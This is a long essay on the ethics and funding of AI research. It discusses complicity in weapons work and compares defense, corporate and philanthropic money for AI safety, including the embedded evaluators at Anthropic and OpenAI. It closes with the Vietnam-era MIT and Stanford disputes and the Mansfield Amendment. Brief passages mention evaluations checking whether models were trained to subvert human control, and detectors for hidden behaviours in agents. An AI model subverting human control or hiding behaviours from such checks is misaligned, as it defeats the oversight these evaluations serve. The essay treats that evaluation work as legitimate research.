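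Some utilitarians try to avoid the conclusion that George should accept by counting side effects, such as the misery he would feel or the example he would set. Williams objects that if accepting is right, George's guilt is irrational by the utilitarian's own standards, and that hardly anyone will notice what an unknown chemist does. This is convincing about George but less so about a prominent AI researcher, whose students and colleagues may well follow the researcher's example.

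A better utilitarian reply is that George's opposition to chemical weapons could do good for decades, through his votes, protests and conversations, and that taking the job might destroy that opposition. A utilitarian can count this possible loss heavily against accepting.

The people the weapons might kill could reasonably object that George is too concerned with his own moral purity. Williams didn't think integrity always outweighs other considerations. In a companion case, a traveler can save 19 of 20 prisoners by shooting one himself, and Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that he should. Integrity gives George a strong reason to refuse, but a large enough difference in lives could outweigh it.

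In Lepora and Goodin's view, George could be right to accept and still bear some responsibility for contributing to a wrong. They think such a contribution can be the right choice if it is the only way to achieve a greater good, as when an aid agency supplies a warlord to feed starving people. It is still a contribution to a wrong, even when the intentions are good.

George's case is unusually simple because he knows who will replace him and how that person will behave, while real decisions are less clear. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) describes how its writer drafted 25 pages of contract language and oversight mechanisms for Google's Pentagon deal and sent them to Demis Hassabis, the lab's chief executive. Google signed a contract that lacked restrictions the writer considered essential, and the writer then left, feeling unable to stay "in good conscience". Williams would recognize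 this as a good reason to leave even if the resignation didn't change the contract.

### Kuipers's refusal and Forge's argument

The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers has refused military funding since finishing his doctorate in the late 1970s. According to Trinity News, the only funding he could find at the time was for smart cruise missiles, so he waited for a civilian sponsor. He later turned down harmless military projects too, though he acknowledged that military agencies pay for some "virtuous research". He described his refusal as a form of testimony, which "has to be clear and visible to be useful."

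Kuipers therefore doesn't need to show that every defense grant leads to a weapon. If he accepted the good projects, he would have to explain each one, and his message would become unclear. Refusing all defense grants makes his position easy to understand and hard to refute, but he gives up research that he agrees is worth doing. His position is also more demanding than a targeted refusal like that of David Parnas, who resigned from a missile-defense panel in 1985 because he thought the system could never be trusted. Kuipers's rule also doesn't prevent others from using his published work in weapons.

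The philosopher John Forge argues that weapons research is "both morally wrong and not morally justified." According to the publisher's description of *The Morality of Weapons Research*, he reasons that research is the first step in producing weapons, that weapons are the means to harm, and that harming people without justification is always wrong. He does not assume pacifism, and he accepts that states may defend themselves. In an earlier article with almost the same title, Forge also denies that any weapon is inherently defensive and says engineers have a duty not to provide the means to harm.

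According to a review by Leveringhaus, he criticizes applied research that invents, develops or improves weapons. His criticism probably wouldn't apply to the theorem, but it would apply to the defense fitted to a targeting system. Machine learning researchers call it a "defense" because it resists attacks on the classifier, but it makes the drone better at finding people.

Forge's position is harder to defend when a country faces invasion. If the country is entitled to fight back, it needs weapons, and someone has to design them. One answer is that a design outlives the war, and the designer can't control who will use it in 30 years. That is a serious worry, but an attacker's engineers may not share it, and a country whose engineers all followed Forge's rule could end up defenseless. Forge doesn't treat the rule as absolute, so he can allow exceptions, but an engineer still has to decide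 when one applies.

### The defense of military work

Just-war theory holds that a war needs a just cause and that, even in a just war, soldiers must distinguish combatants from civilians and avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. On the usual version of this view, killing an enemy soldier in a just war is not wrong, so the researcher who repairs IARPA's classifier is not complicit in wrongdoing by contributing to such a killing. The researcher may even have a duty to repair it, because an army must be able to recognize civilians to spare them.

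The best moral argument for robustness research is that it could reduce mistaken killings by making classifiers more reliable, but correct classification doesn't make a killing lawful. The laws of war protect medics and surrendering soldiers, who may both be wearing military uniforms. A classifier could correctly label them as soldiers and still lead to an unlawful killing. The researcher also doesn't choose which war the classifier will be used in.

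Others appeal to national defense. The bioethicist Jonathan Moreno, whom Horgan quotes in *Should Scientists and Engineers Resist Taking Military Money?*, believes the US may seek advantages over its potential enemies. He wrote that neuroscience might produce methods "morally superior to other tactics", such as chemicals that incapacitate people instead of bombs that kill them. According to Mind Matters (2020), the engineering professor Robert Marks has argued that superiority in AI can deter or shorten wars. Perhaps it can, but his claim concerns a whole country's lead in AI, which a single grant will rarely decide.

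Another kind of justification is based on democratic authority. Voters choose a government to decide how to defend them, and engineers, a small and unelected group, could gain a veto if they withheld their skills whenever they disliked a policy. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), in *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*, quote Alexander Karp, head of the software company Palantir, who said that people sent into danger are owed "what they need to do their job". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave a similar reason for bidding on a Pentagon contract in 2018, and added that doing so would let the company take part in the debate over responsible use.

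One researcher who declines a grant isn't vetoing anything, since the government can ask someone else. An elected government's decisions can also still be wrong, and foreigners killed in a strike had no vote. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, worried that military organizations "put duty before morality", and a researcher who relies entirely on democratic authority would be doing the same.

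Defense money can also pay for work unrelated to weapons. Horgan describes how the political scientist Gene Sharp used a 1968 grant from the agency now called DARPA to study nonviolent resistance, and argued that defense departments should fund alternatives to violence. Sharp's writings reportedly inspired movements that brought down governments in Serbia and Tunisia. When a defense contractor asked Horgan for ideas on fighting terrorism in 2005, he suggested distributing Sharp's work, but the contractor rejected the idea as "too political".

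### Implicated without being guilty

In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026), AI researchers in Montreal, set aside the question of blame and borrow the idea of an "implicated subject" from the scholar Michael Rothberg. Implicated people contribute to an unjust system or benefit from it "without being themselves direct agents of harm". On this view, AI researchers are implicated in AI weapons through their funding, salaries and status, whether or not anyone can trace a strike to their papers. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia agree with Widder and colleagues that calling work "basic research" doesn't excuse anyone.

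They advise researchers to refuse military money where possible and look for civilian grants, trustworthy foundations or crowdfunding. They expect more of tenured professors than of students, and note that international students may face greater risks if they protest. Researchers who can't avoid the money should examine how their work serves military agendas and consider ways to "sabotage" those agendas collectively. Researchers can campaign openly against a program and still do honest research, but secretly spoiling work they have agreed to do is dishonest and could endanger anyone who relies on the result.

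The idea of implication explains why a researcher might feel uneasy about a system that no individual controls. It is much less useful for choosing between two awards, because the mathematician and the drone engineer are both implicated. That comparison still depends on knowledge, closeness and the other factors.

### What AI professionals told CSET

Aiken and colleagues ran a survey for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University. Between March and May 2020, they emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at US companies and got 160 responses, a rate of 4%. Of the 140 who gave their general view of working on AI projects funded by the Defense Department, 38% were positive, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter were negative.

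The intended use made a big difference. The researchers randomly assigned people to read about different hypothetical contracts and asked whether they would work on them. 86% were willing to work on predicting extreme weather for disaster relief in the US, compared with 42% for augmented-reality headsets to make US soldiers more effective in battle. The groups were small (the 42% was 8 people out of 19), but the overall gap between humanitarian and battlefield projects was statistically significant.

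When asked for the most convincing reason not to do such work, 59% of those who answered mentioned causing harm. A majority also said they would be more willing if the money were only for basic research, which is roughly the choice someone worried about blame would make under the complicity theories.

The respondents resembled the wider group in location, employer size and type of work, but the 96% who didn't reply may have had different opinions. The survey also covered company employees rather than academics, and it is more than six years old, so it can't show how researchers feel about 2026 contracts.

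People whose employers had done defense-funded research were more positive than others, especially if they had worked on the projects themselves. What they saw may have reassured them, or people with strong objections may have avoided those employers.

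## Comparing defense money with corporate and philanthropic money

Researchers who turn down defense money usually need another funder, which will have its own interests. Foundations generally leave researchers the most freedom, but most of their AI safety money comes from a few donors. Only AI companies can offer access to their unreleased models, but they want some control over what researchers publish about those models. Defense awards can be large, but they can end abruptly for political reasons. Funding from civilian agencies has lately been no steadier.

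### How much each source offers

Nobody seems to keep a regular count of AI safety money by source. The available figures come from announcements and cover different periods and purposes, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

AI Forge, on the defense side, offered up to $1.5 million per project in its first round. The biggest corporate figure comes from Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting company, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity to evaluate advanced AI. That is at least $200 million a year from each company, enough to fund 133 AI Forge projects at the full $1.5 million. But the investment isn't a grant fund, and much of the money will presumably stay inside the two companies.

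The main philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. In February 2025 it opened a call for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million within five months.

Civilian government agencies have offered less. In 2023, the NSF announced $10.9 million in awards under a safe machine learning program that Open Philanthropy helped fund. Britain's AI Security Institute launched the £15 million Alignment Project in July 2025, with Anthropic among its partners.

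### Who picks the question

Foundations publish lists of topics much as DARPA does. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call named 21 research areas, so an applicant with an unusual idea had to fit it into one of them. A foundation is less likely than DARPA to require a demonstration at the end or to ask how the work helps its own operations.

Companies can set much narrower limits. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would send staff to work inside the company and examine its safety measures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's expectations for each. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI, will test four claims, including that training gave models no incentive to subvert human control. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, may set its own priorities, but the first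 phase covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards.

These are good questions, and Apollo had already studied similar ones with OpenAI. But if METR suspected a different training run, it would need OpenAI's agreement to examine it.

OpenAI has this influence even over some assessors it does not pay. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that the nonprofit laboratory is taking no payment, although OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide equipment and desks. Transluce can ask for more access during the work, and OpenAI will decide whether to give it.

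### Who can delay or redact publication

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access in September 2026. Anthropic went first, announcing in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but can require redactions within categories agreed in advance. Dmytro Syzov's Ukrainian account of the terms (2026) gives Anthropic's examples of these categories: customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

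The table compares these terms with two of OpenAI's agreements. The details of Apollo's agreement come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and from the statements Mowshowitz quotes.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training records and researchers | A handful of models and some internal evaluations |
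| What the company may redact | Material in set categories, as Anthropic interprets them | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Further limits | None announced | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Can't publish results on internal-only models |
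| May the evaluator describe the effect of redactions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's principles for safety assessors include a period for fixing problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay is reasonable for a security flaw that someone could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that the company's tests are poor.

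The right to describe redactions has already proved useful. In November 2026 METR published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other developers move faster. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this report, which is more than the categories announced in October allow. METR had begun the work in August, so the two sides may have agreed on the terms before that announcement.

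METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, which were not especially comfortable for Anthropic. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes how the report added to fears that AI might soon build its own successors, and some people called for regulation. But outsiders have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see.

Critics think OpenAI's terms are worse. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce itself says its access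 is not comparable to an employee's.

A defense contract with the disclosure clause is stricter than any of these agreements, and the clause probably covers even a statement that the sponsor had removed something. A campus team whose defense work counts as fundamental research is freer than all three evaluators. Foundations and the NSF don't normally review papers before publication.

### How suddenly support can end

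In March 2025 the Defense Department canceled 91 social science studies on subjects including climate change and migration. Some were part of its Minerva program, which began in 2008. The department said it would save more than $30 million in the first year and put the money toward technologies for future battlefields. Robust AI is much closer to the department's current priorities, so an AI team is less likely to lose its funding this way. But the department had once asked for research on the Minerva teams' subjects too, and its priorities could change again.

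A researcher can also run into trouble because of their university. In February 2026, Hegseth announced that the War Department would cut its academic ties with Harvard, which he accused of fostering "globalist and radical ideologies" in officers who studied there. The department said it would end graduate-level military education, fellowships and certificate programs there from the 2026–27 school year, though current students can finish. The announcement doesn't cancel any research grants.

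Harvard still had reason to worry about its research funding. Higher Ed Dive reports that the university received about $300 million from the Defense Department between fiscal 2020 and 2024, and that a spokesperson declined to say whether research money was at risk. Hegseth also said the department would evaluate its graduate programs at other universities.

Choosing a civilian agency over the Defense Department wouldn't have protected a Harvard laboratory from the funding freeze of April 2025. The government froze $2.2 billion of the university's research funding, and a judge struck down the freeze that September. Most of the frozen money was probably civilian, since the NIH alone had been giving Harvard over $400 million a year, compared with an average of about $60 million from the Defense Department.

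The NSF has also cut budgets midyear. In June 2026, according to van Deelen (2026), program managers in one mathematics and physical sciences unit were told in a memo that their budget was 30% below the previous year's $260 million. They were asked to withdraw award recommendations and not to tell researchers. By then the agency had made an eighth as many new grants as in 2025, although its total budget was only 3% smaller. Van Deelen's sources suspected that the agency was moving money to X-Labs, a new $1.5 billion program.

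Some philanthropic funding also collapsed suddenly in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its charitable arm, the Future Fund, had committed about $160 million by that September, some of it to AI safety. The fund's staff resigned and warned that many promised grants would probably go unpaid.

Some groups also had to return money they had received, because a bankruptcy estate can try to recover earlier payments. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team, said it would return $1.25 million. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours, agreed in 2023 to repay about $26.8 million. A canceled defense award carries less of this risk because the government normally pays for work already done under the agreement.

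Companies can also change their minds quickly. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, then dissolved the team in May 2024. An outside evaluator has even less protection than an internal team. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that Anthropic could revoke METR's authority at any time. Anthropic compares its evaluators to examiners stationed inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments might support embedded evaluators, including by funding them.

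### How concentrated the funders are

An academic computer scientist who loses a defense award can apply to other sponsors. Philanthropic funding for AI safety is much more concentrated. Most of Coefficient Giving's money has come from one couple, Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Applicants that Coefficient Giving rejects can approach smaller funders, but few of these could support a large laboratory for years.

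FTX had briefly looked like a second major source of philanthropic money. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees who had lost money, but it also paused most new commitments in its long-term risk program while it decided how much more selective to be. Groups that had lost FTX grants therefore found the largest remaining donor harder to approach for new work, at a time when many other groups also needed help.

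Company money comes from more places, but only the company that owns an unreleased model can give access to it. An evaluator who falls out with OpenAI can't get the same checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from Google. This gives a company influence even over an evaluator that takes none of its money.

### What the funder gains from a favorable result

An AI company selling a model benefits when an outsider finds it safe. A military that plans to use the model has more reason to want an accurate finding, since its own people could die if the model fails. This is an advantage of defense money for robustness research, but it is weaker when officials' careers depend on a program's success or, as under Hegseth's strategy, when their superiors judge them on speed.

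Evidence that companies have close ties to AI research is strong, but it is less informative about whether they bias the results. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compared large technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's. It examined computer science faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto, and found that more than half of those whose funding could be traced had received money from such companies. The paper argued that this funding could influence which questions academics ask and which academics gain prominence, but it didn't show that the funded professors reached conclusions more favorable to the companies.

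*The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with an industry coauthor rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Gnewuch and colleagues (2025) counted funding acknowledgments in papers at ten top conferences and found that the industry-funded share rose from under 2% in 2015 to over 11% in 2020. The two studies used different sets of papers, but together they suggest that companies influence AI research more by employing researchers than by giving them grants.

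Medicine has better evidence of funding bias because many teams test the same kinds of product. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) found that studies paid for by drug and medical device manufacturers were about a third more likely to reach favorable conclusions than other studies. AI safety has no comparable analysis, and a drug trial isn't much like a test for deception in an AI model, but funding probably biases AI researchers too.

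Refusing payment removes only part of the problem. METR took no money from Anthropic for its November assessment, though it received free tokens for the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Gyges points instead to METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

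Other evaluators have commercial interests. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially, but its partner Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence.

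Donors rarely profit from a particular finding, but they do have some interests at stake. FTX put about $500 million into Anthropic, and Moskovitz was also an early investor. A foundation that believes AI could be catastrophic may also prefer applicants who share that belief, and a researcher who finds that a feared behavior is rare might worry that the grant won't be renewed.

### Three offers for one project

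Suppose a university team wants to spend a year testing whether detectors can catch hidden behaviors in AI agents, and it has three offers. A defense program would pay $1.2 million, including overhead, which the university charges at 50% of direct research costs. A foundation would pay $880,000 but allows only 10% for overhead. An AI company would provide computing worth $400,000 and access to an unreleased model, but no salaries.

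The defense award leaves $1.2 million ÷ 1.5, or $800,000, for the research itself. The foundation grant leaves $880,000 ÷ 1.1, which is also $800,000. The team's department may prefer the larger award because it contributes more to buildings and administration, but the team can do the same amount of work with either.

| | Defense subcontract | Company access | Foundation grant |
|---|---|---|---|
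| Who picks the question | The team, within a published topic | The company sets the scope | The team, within a broad area |
| Control over publication | None, with a written fundamental research determination | Redactions, and nothing on the unreleased model | None |
| How it could end early | A change of priorities, or a dispute with the university | The company withdraws access | The donor fails or loses interest |
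| Possible replacements | Other agencies | None for that model | A few large donors |
| What the funder gains from a favorable result | A system it can field | Reassurance for customers and regulators | Little directly |

If the detectors fail, the team can publish the whole result with either the defense or the foundation money. With the company's money, it can publish failures on released models, but not the most important one, which is on the unreleased model. The unpublished result could still be useful if someone with authority inside the company reads it. Transluce's full findings, for instance, will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

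The foundation grant is the best offer for this project unless the team needs to test the unreleased model. In that case, the team could use the grant to pay salaries and accept the company's access for a second study. The defense award is more attractive if the team wants to test agents in realistic military conditions, or if the foundation can pay for only half the work. A team that doesn't want to help field the agents at all would have reason to decline the defense award, even with equal budgets and freedom to publish.

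### Does mixing funders protect independence?

A laboratory with several funders is less likely to lose all its money at once. Suppose each funder has a 20% chance of withdrawing in a given year, independently of the others. A laboratory with one funder has a 20% chance of losing all its money. With three equal funders, the chance falls to 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. The average loss is the same, but the chance of losing at least one funder rises to 49%, so the laboratory will face smaller losses more often.

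Funders are often less independent of one another than they appear. In 2025, a Harvard laboratory with Defense Department and NSF grants depended on the same government for both. A group funded by Open Philanthropy and the NSF's safety program was also relying partly on the same donors for both grants. A team counting its funders should check who could stop each source of money.

Mixing funding sources can make publication harder. If a paper draws on confidential material from three sponsors, and each has an independent 10% chance of blocking it, the chance that at least one will do so is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Adding a foundation grant does not weaken a company's redaction rights or a defense contract's disclosure clause.

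Mixed funding therefore protects a laboratory best when each sponsor pays for a separate project and the laboratory could withstand the loss of any one sponsor. Suppose it spends $900,000 a year, a third from each of three sponsors, and has $150,000 in reserve. If one sponsor leaves, the reserve covers the gap for six months, which may be long enough to find a replacement or let a student finish. If one sponsor provides $700,000 and leaves, the same reserve lasts less than three months, so the laboratory will find it much harder to refuse that sponsor's requests.

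## How universities and Congress limited defense research during the Vietnam War

In 1969, protesters at MIT and Stanford demanded rules that would bind everyone at their universities, instead of leaving each laboratory to choose its own sponsors. Both universities gave up the institutes that had attracted the most protest, but those institutes continued their military work as independent organizations. Also in 1969, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted the research that the Defense Department could fund. The amendment ended a few hundred projects and led the department to tie the rest more explicitly to military needs.

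### MIT and the Instrumentation Laboratory

The MIT Instrumentation Laboratory designed systems that guide missiles and spacecraft without external signals. According to *Draper at 25*, the laboratory's own history (Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag, 1998), it employed more than 2,000 people at the height of the Apollo program, half of them on NASA contracts. It also designed the guidance for Poseidon, a submarine-launched nuclear missile. Protesters objected most to Poseidon's ability to deliver several warheads, which they expected to speed up the arms race.

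On March 4, 1969, students and faculty stopped research for a day to protest military work on campus. The organizers disagreed about how far to go. According to a book review on the history site Bunk, the faculty's group, the Union of Concerned Scientists, persuaded the administration to endorse a day of reflection, which greatly weakened the students' strike.

In April the student-led group demanded a moratorium on all weapons research. MIT's president, Howard Johnson, refused, but set up a panel of students, faculty and laboratory staff under William Pounds, dean of the management school. MIT accepted no new classified projects while the panel met, though existing military projects continued. Many activists wanted MIT to keep the laboratory but have its engineers do less weapons work, or none, and turn to peaceful problems.

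The panel also assumed that the laboratory would stay, and recommended less secrecy and a better balance between military and civilian research. MIT's executive committee then ruled that the university should take on no new work designing systems "intended for operational deployment as military weapons", but could still develop technology with defense applications. The rule classified research by how close it came to a finished weapon, much as today's defense budget separates early and late categories.

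Johnson gave MIT's two big defense laboratories the 1969–70 academic year to show that they could work under the new policy. Charles Stark Draper, who had founded the Instrumentation Laboratory, challenged the policy and left as director in October 1969. The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy* (1969) described this as a retirement, but Draper said he had been fired. Some protesters also distrusted the policy. *M. I. T. Labs to Continue War Research, Says NAC* (Sternhell, 1969) reported that an antiwar coalition had obtained a private memo by Draper's successor, Charles Miller, and claimed it proved that the plan to convert the laboratories was "nothing but a fraud". Miller strongly denied this.

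A committee under the chemist John Sheehan, nicknamed the "Morals Committee", began to review every research proposal from the two laboratories. MIT soon held up the Instrumentation Laboratory's proposal to design the guidance for Trident I, the Navy's next submarine missile, because it might violate the new policy. In May 1970 Johnson announced that Lincoln Laboratory's work complied with the policy but the Instrumentation Laboratory's did not. MIT would keep Lincoln Laboratory and give up the Instrumentation Laboratory, which it had renamed after Draper.

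Draper Laboratory took three years to separate from MIT. It became an independent nonprofit on July 1, 1973, and kept all its government contracts. The Navy had given it the Trident I guidance work in 1971, while it was still a division of MIT. Trident I entered service in 1979, and the laboratory later designed guidance for the Air Force's MX missile and for Trident II. Wiltshire reported in *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection*, after the separation, that nuclear guidance systems dominated the laboratory's priorities.

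The missile work continued under another owner, and MIT no longer had any say in it. Morgan and colleagues list easier decisions, "without the involvement of the Institute hierarchy", as one benefit of independence. That hierarchy had included the committee that could delay a missile proposal. The change gave protesters who wanted MIT to have no part in nuclear missiles most of what they asked for, but it gave nothing to those who wanted fewer or less accurate missiles.

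### Stanford's ban on classified research

The argument at Stanford began over secrecy in 1966, when the administration admitted that its electronics laboratories had run a study of communications and surveillance for the CIA for eight years, alongside classified work for the armed services. *The Cold War and American Science* (Leslie, 1993) describes how the engineers defended these contracts by appealing to academic freedom, which they said included a professor's freedom to do secret research. One of them, Frederick Terman, pointed out that Harvard publicly banned classified research but let professors do it as consultants or through joint programs with MIT. A faculty committee studied the question for a year and largely endorsed the existing arrangements.

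Protesters also objected to the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a nonprofit that the university had set up in 1946 to do commercial research. It had lost money until it turned to military contracts. By 1965, government contracts brought in 82% of its revenue, with about 64% of the total coming from the military. Its projects included studies of chemical weapons and of surveillance for fighting insurgents in Thailand.

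On April 9, 1969, students began a nine-day occupation of the Applied Electronics Laboratory, where they used the print shop to publish exposés of the laboratory's research. About 8,000 people then attended an outdoor meeting and voted overwhelmingly to commend the protesters for drawing attention to the research. On April 24, the academic senate passed rules that effectively ended classified research on campus.

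The electronics laboratories had about $2 million in classified contracts that broke the new rules. One laboratory closed by the fall. Twenty-five of its staff moved to SRI with $800,000 in contracts, and six others started their own businesses. It isn't clear what happened to the rest of the contracts, but much of the secret work evidently moved a few miles instead of stopping. Unclassified military research stayed on campus. Students began a survey that October and compiled a file of about 100 Defense Department contracts.

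A committee of Stanford faculty and students disagreed over what to do with SRI. Most members wanted the university to sell SRI to itself, on condition that it give up chemical weapons, counterinsurgency and other "morally offensive" research. A minority wanted the university to take control and redirect the work. SRI's staff had little sympathy for any restrictions. In May 1969 the trustees decided to separate SRI from the university without conditions, because they thought special restraints would cripple a first-rate institute.

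SRI agreed to pay Stanford 1% of its gross revenue, up to a total of $25 million. At its 1969 revenue of $58 million, SRI would have paid $580,000 a year and taken about 43 years to reach that total. Stanford therefore kept receiving a small share of SRI's military income after giving up control of SRI's work. SRI still does defense research and built some of the detectors for TrojAI.

The students who surveyed Stanford's defense contracts also noticed that professors emphasized the fundamental scientific questions in their projects, while military officials emphasized the military applications of the same work. The Army's chief scientist told the students that basic research, "like beauty, is in the eye of the beholder". Defense Department officials would soon face the same difficulty, when Congress made them judge thousands of projects by their military relevance.

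### The wording of the Mansfield Amendment

Senator Mike Mansfield wanted civilian agencies to pay for more of the country's basic research. His amendment is section 203 of *Public Law 91-121*, which authorized defense spending for fiscal year 1970 and became law on November 19, 1969. Later accounts often misdate the amendment. A 1985 *Physics Today* article, for example, attached it to the 1972 defense budget.

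The amendment barred the Defense Department from funding any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The restriction applied only to money authorized by the same act, which covered a single year.

Congress loosened the test in section 204 of *Public Law 91-441*, enacted on October 7, 1970. A project now needed only a "potential relationship" to a military function, and the function no longer had to be specific. The secretary of defense also got to decide whether a project met the test. The test covered money from "this or any other Act", so it wasn't limited to one year.

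The Army had funded a mathematician's work on Riemann surfaces, a topic in pure geometry, for 16 years. Five Army laboratories had backed the project while admitting that it had no direct application to their needs. The Army dropped it under the 1969 wording. Under the 1970 wording, the secretary could probably have kept it by deciding that it might be useful one day.

In the same law, Congress stated its opinion that the NSF should provide a larger share of federal support for basic research, but the law gave the NSF no money.

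### How the agencies applied it

Mansfield asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to check what the Defense Department had done. GAO's *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* (1970) found that the department had given its agencies no common criteria for "direct and apparent," so each agency decided for itself what the phrase meant, and the results varied widely.

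| Agency | Basic research projects reviewed | Projects disqualified | Share disqualified | Fiscal 1970 money in disqualified projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 1,579 | 64 | 4.1% | $0.4 million |
| Navy | 2,493 | 219 | 8.8% | $4.6 million |
| Air Force | 1,896 | 151 | 8.0% | $3.9 million |
| ARPA | 403 | 0 | 0% | None |
| Defense Atomic Support Agency | 258 | 0 | 0% | None |

The agencies disqualified 434 projects out of about 6,600. Of the disqualified projects, 220 had received fiscal 1970 money, totaling $8.8 million, about 2% of the $379 million available for basic research. Most of that money paid for work that the agencies had already funded or were doing themselves, so they canceled only $2.2 million of planned spending. The long-term loss was larger, because many projects had run for years and would probably have continued. The Air Force alone had put nearly $19 million into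 72 of its disqualified projects in earlier years.

Officials usually dropped a project because a civilian agency was responsible for the subject or because any military use was too remote. After 14 years, the Navy stopped funding research on preventing tooth decay through diet because it decided that most sailors didn't serve long enough for this to make a difference. The Air Force stopped studying the migration of whistling swans, which could collide with aircraft. It also ended 26 of its 27 nuclear physics projects.

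Whether a project was judged relevant to the military depended largely on who reviewed it. The first Navy reviewers rejected five of 200 general physics projects, but their superiors raised the number to 47. In the Air Force, a senior official reinstated 73 of the 88 astronomy projects that a review team had rejected. Officials told GAO that the right phrases could make almost any research look relevant to the military.

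There seems to be no reliable figure for how much money moved to the NSF. GAO noted an increase in the NSF's budget request for fiscal 1971, meant partly to rescue good projects that the Defense Department had dropped, but didn't give the amount. Replacing the 1970 money in the disqualified projects would have taken $8.8 million. The full cost was probably higher, because the other 214 projects were running on money from earlier years.

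### The effect on AI research

AI researchers had good reason to worry about the amendment, because most federal support for AI came from ARPA and other parts of the Defense Department, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2009), a history of the field, says the department's AI sponsors had to work within the amendment's limits and emphasize applications more. It gives the example of the Information Sciences Institute at the University of Southern California, which began in 1972 specifically to pursue applications and got much of its early money from ARPA.

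But ARPA didn't disqualify any projects, and it had started turning toward military work before the amendment. Its director told Congress that he and his deputy had reviewed every project in late 1967 and early 1968, looking for research that could make a real military difference. Because of the amendment, ARPA now needed a written statement of each project's military relevance, which contractors sometimes helped to write. From January 1970, it required one with every request for a new or extended project.

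GAO thought ARPA had been too lenient. It questioned a project worth nearly $9.6 million to build computer tools for behavioral scientists, and suggested the NSF might be a better sponsor. If that project could pass, an AI laboratory could presumably find a military use for its work too. The count of disqualified projects leaves out any researchers who never applied because they didn't want to write such a statement or couldn't write one honestly.

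Congress also cut its authorization for defense research and development by about 2%, from $7.22 billion in the 1969 act to $7.05 billion in the 1970 act, while prices were rising by around 5% a year. The amount for the group of defense agencies that included ARPA barely changed, so it also lost value to inflation. AI researchers would have felt some of this budget pressure even without the amendment.

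George Heilmeier, who became director of DARPA in 1975, pressed AI researchers for practical military uses. The agency declined to fund a follow-up when its five-year program on speech understanding ended in 1976, more than five years after Congress had replaced the strict wording of the Mansfield Amendment. The amendment may have made Heilmeier's demands easier to justify, but he didn't need it to turn down a program whose results he found unconvincing.

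*There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that the AI community grew steadily through the 1970s despite its failures. The amendment probably affected which AI projects ARPA wanted, and how researchers described them, more than how much AI research took place.

### Why the remaining research became more military

The agencies complied with the amendment by dropping the projects furthest from military use, such as those on tooth decay and pure mathematics. Missile guidance research was never at risk because its military relevance was clear. The Defense Department's remaining projects were therefore more military overall, although many people had hoped the amendment would reduce the military's influence on universities.

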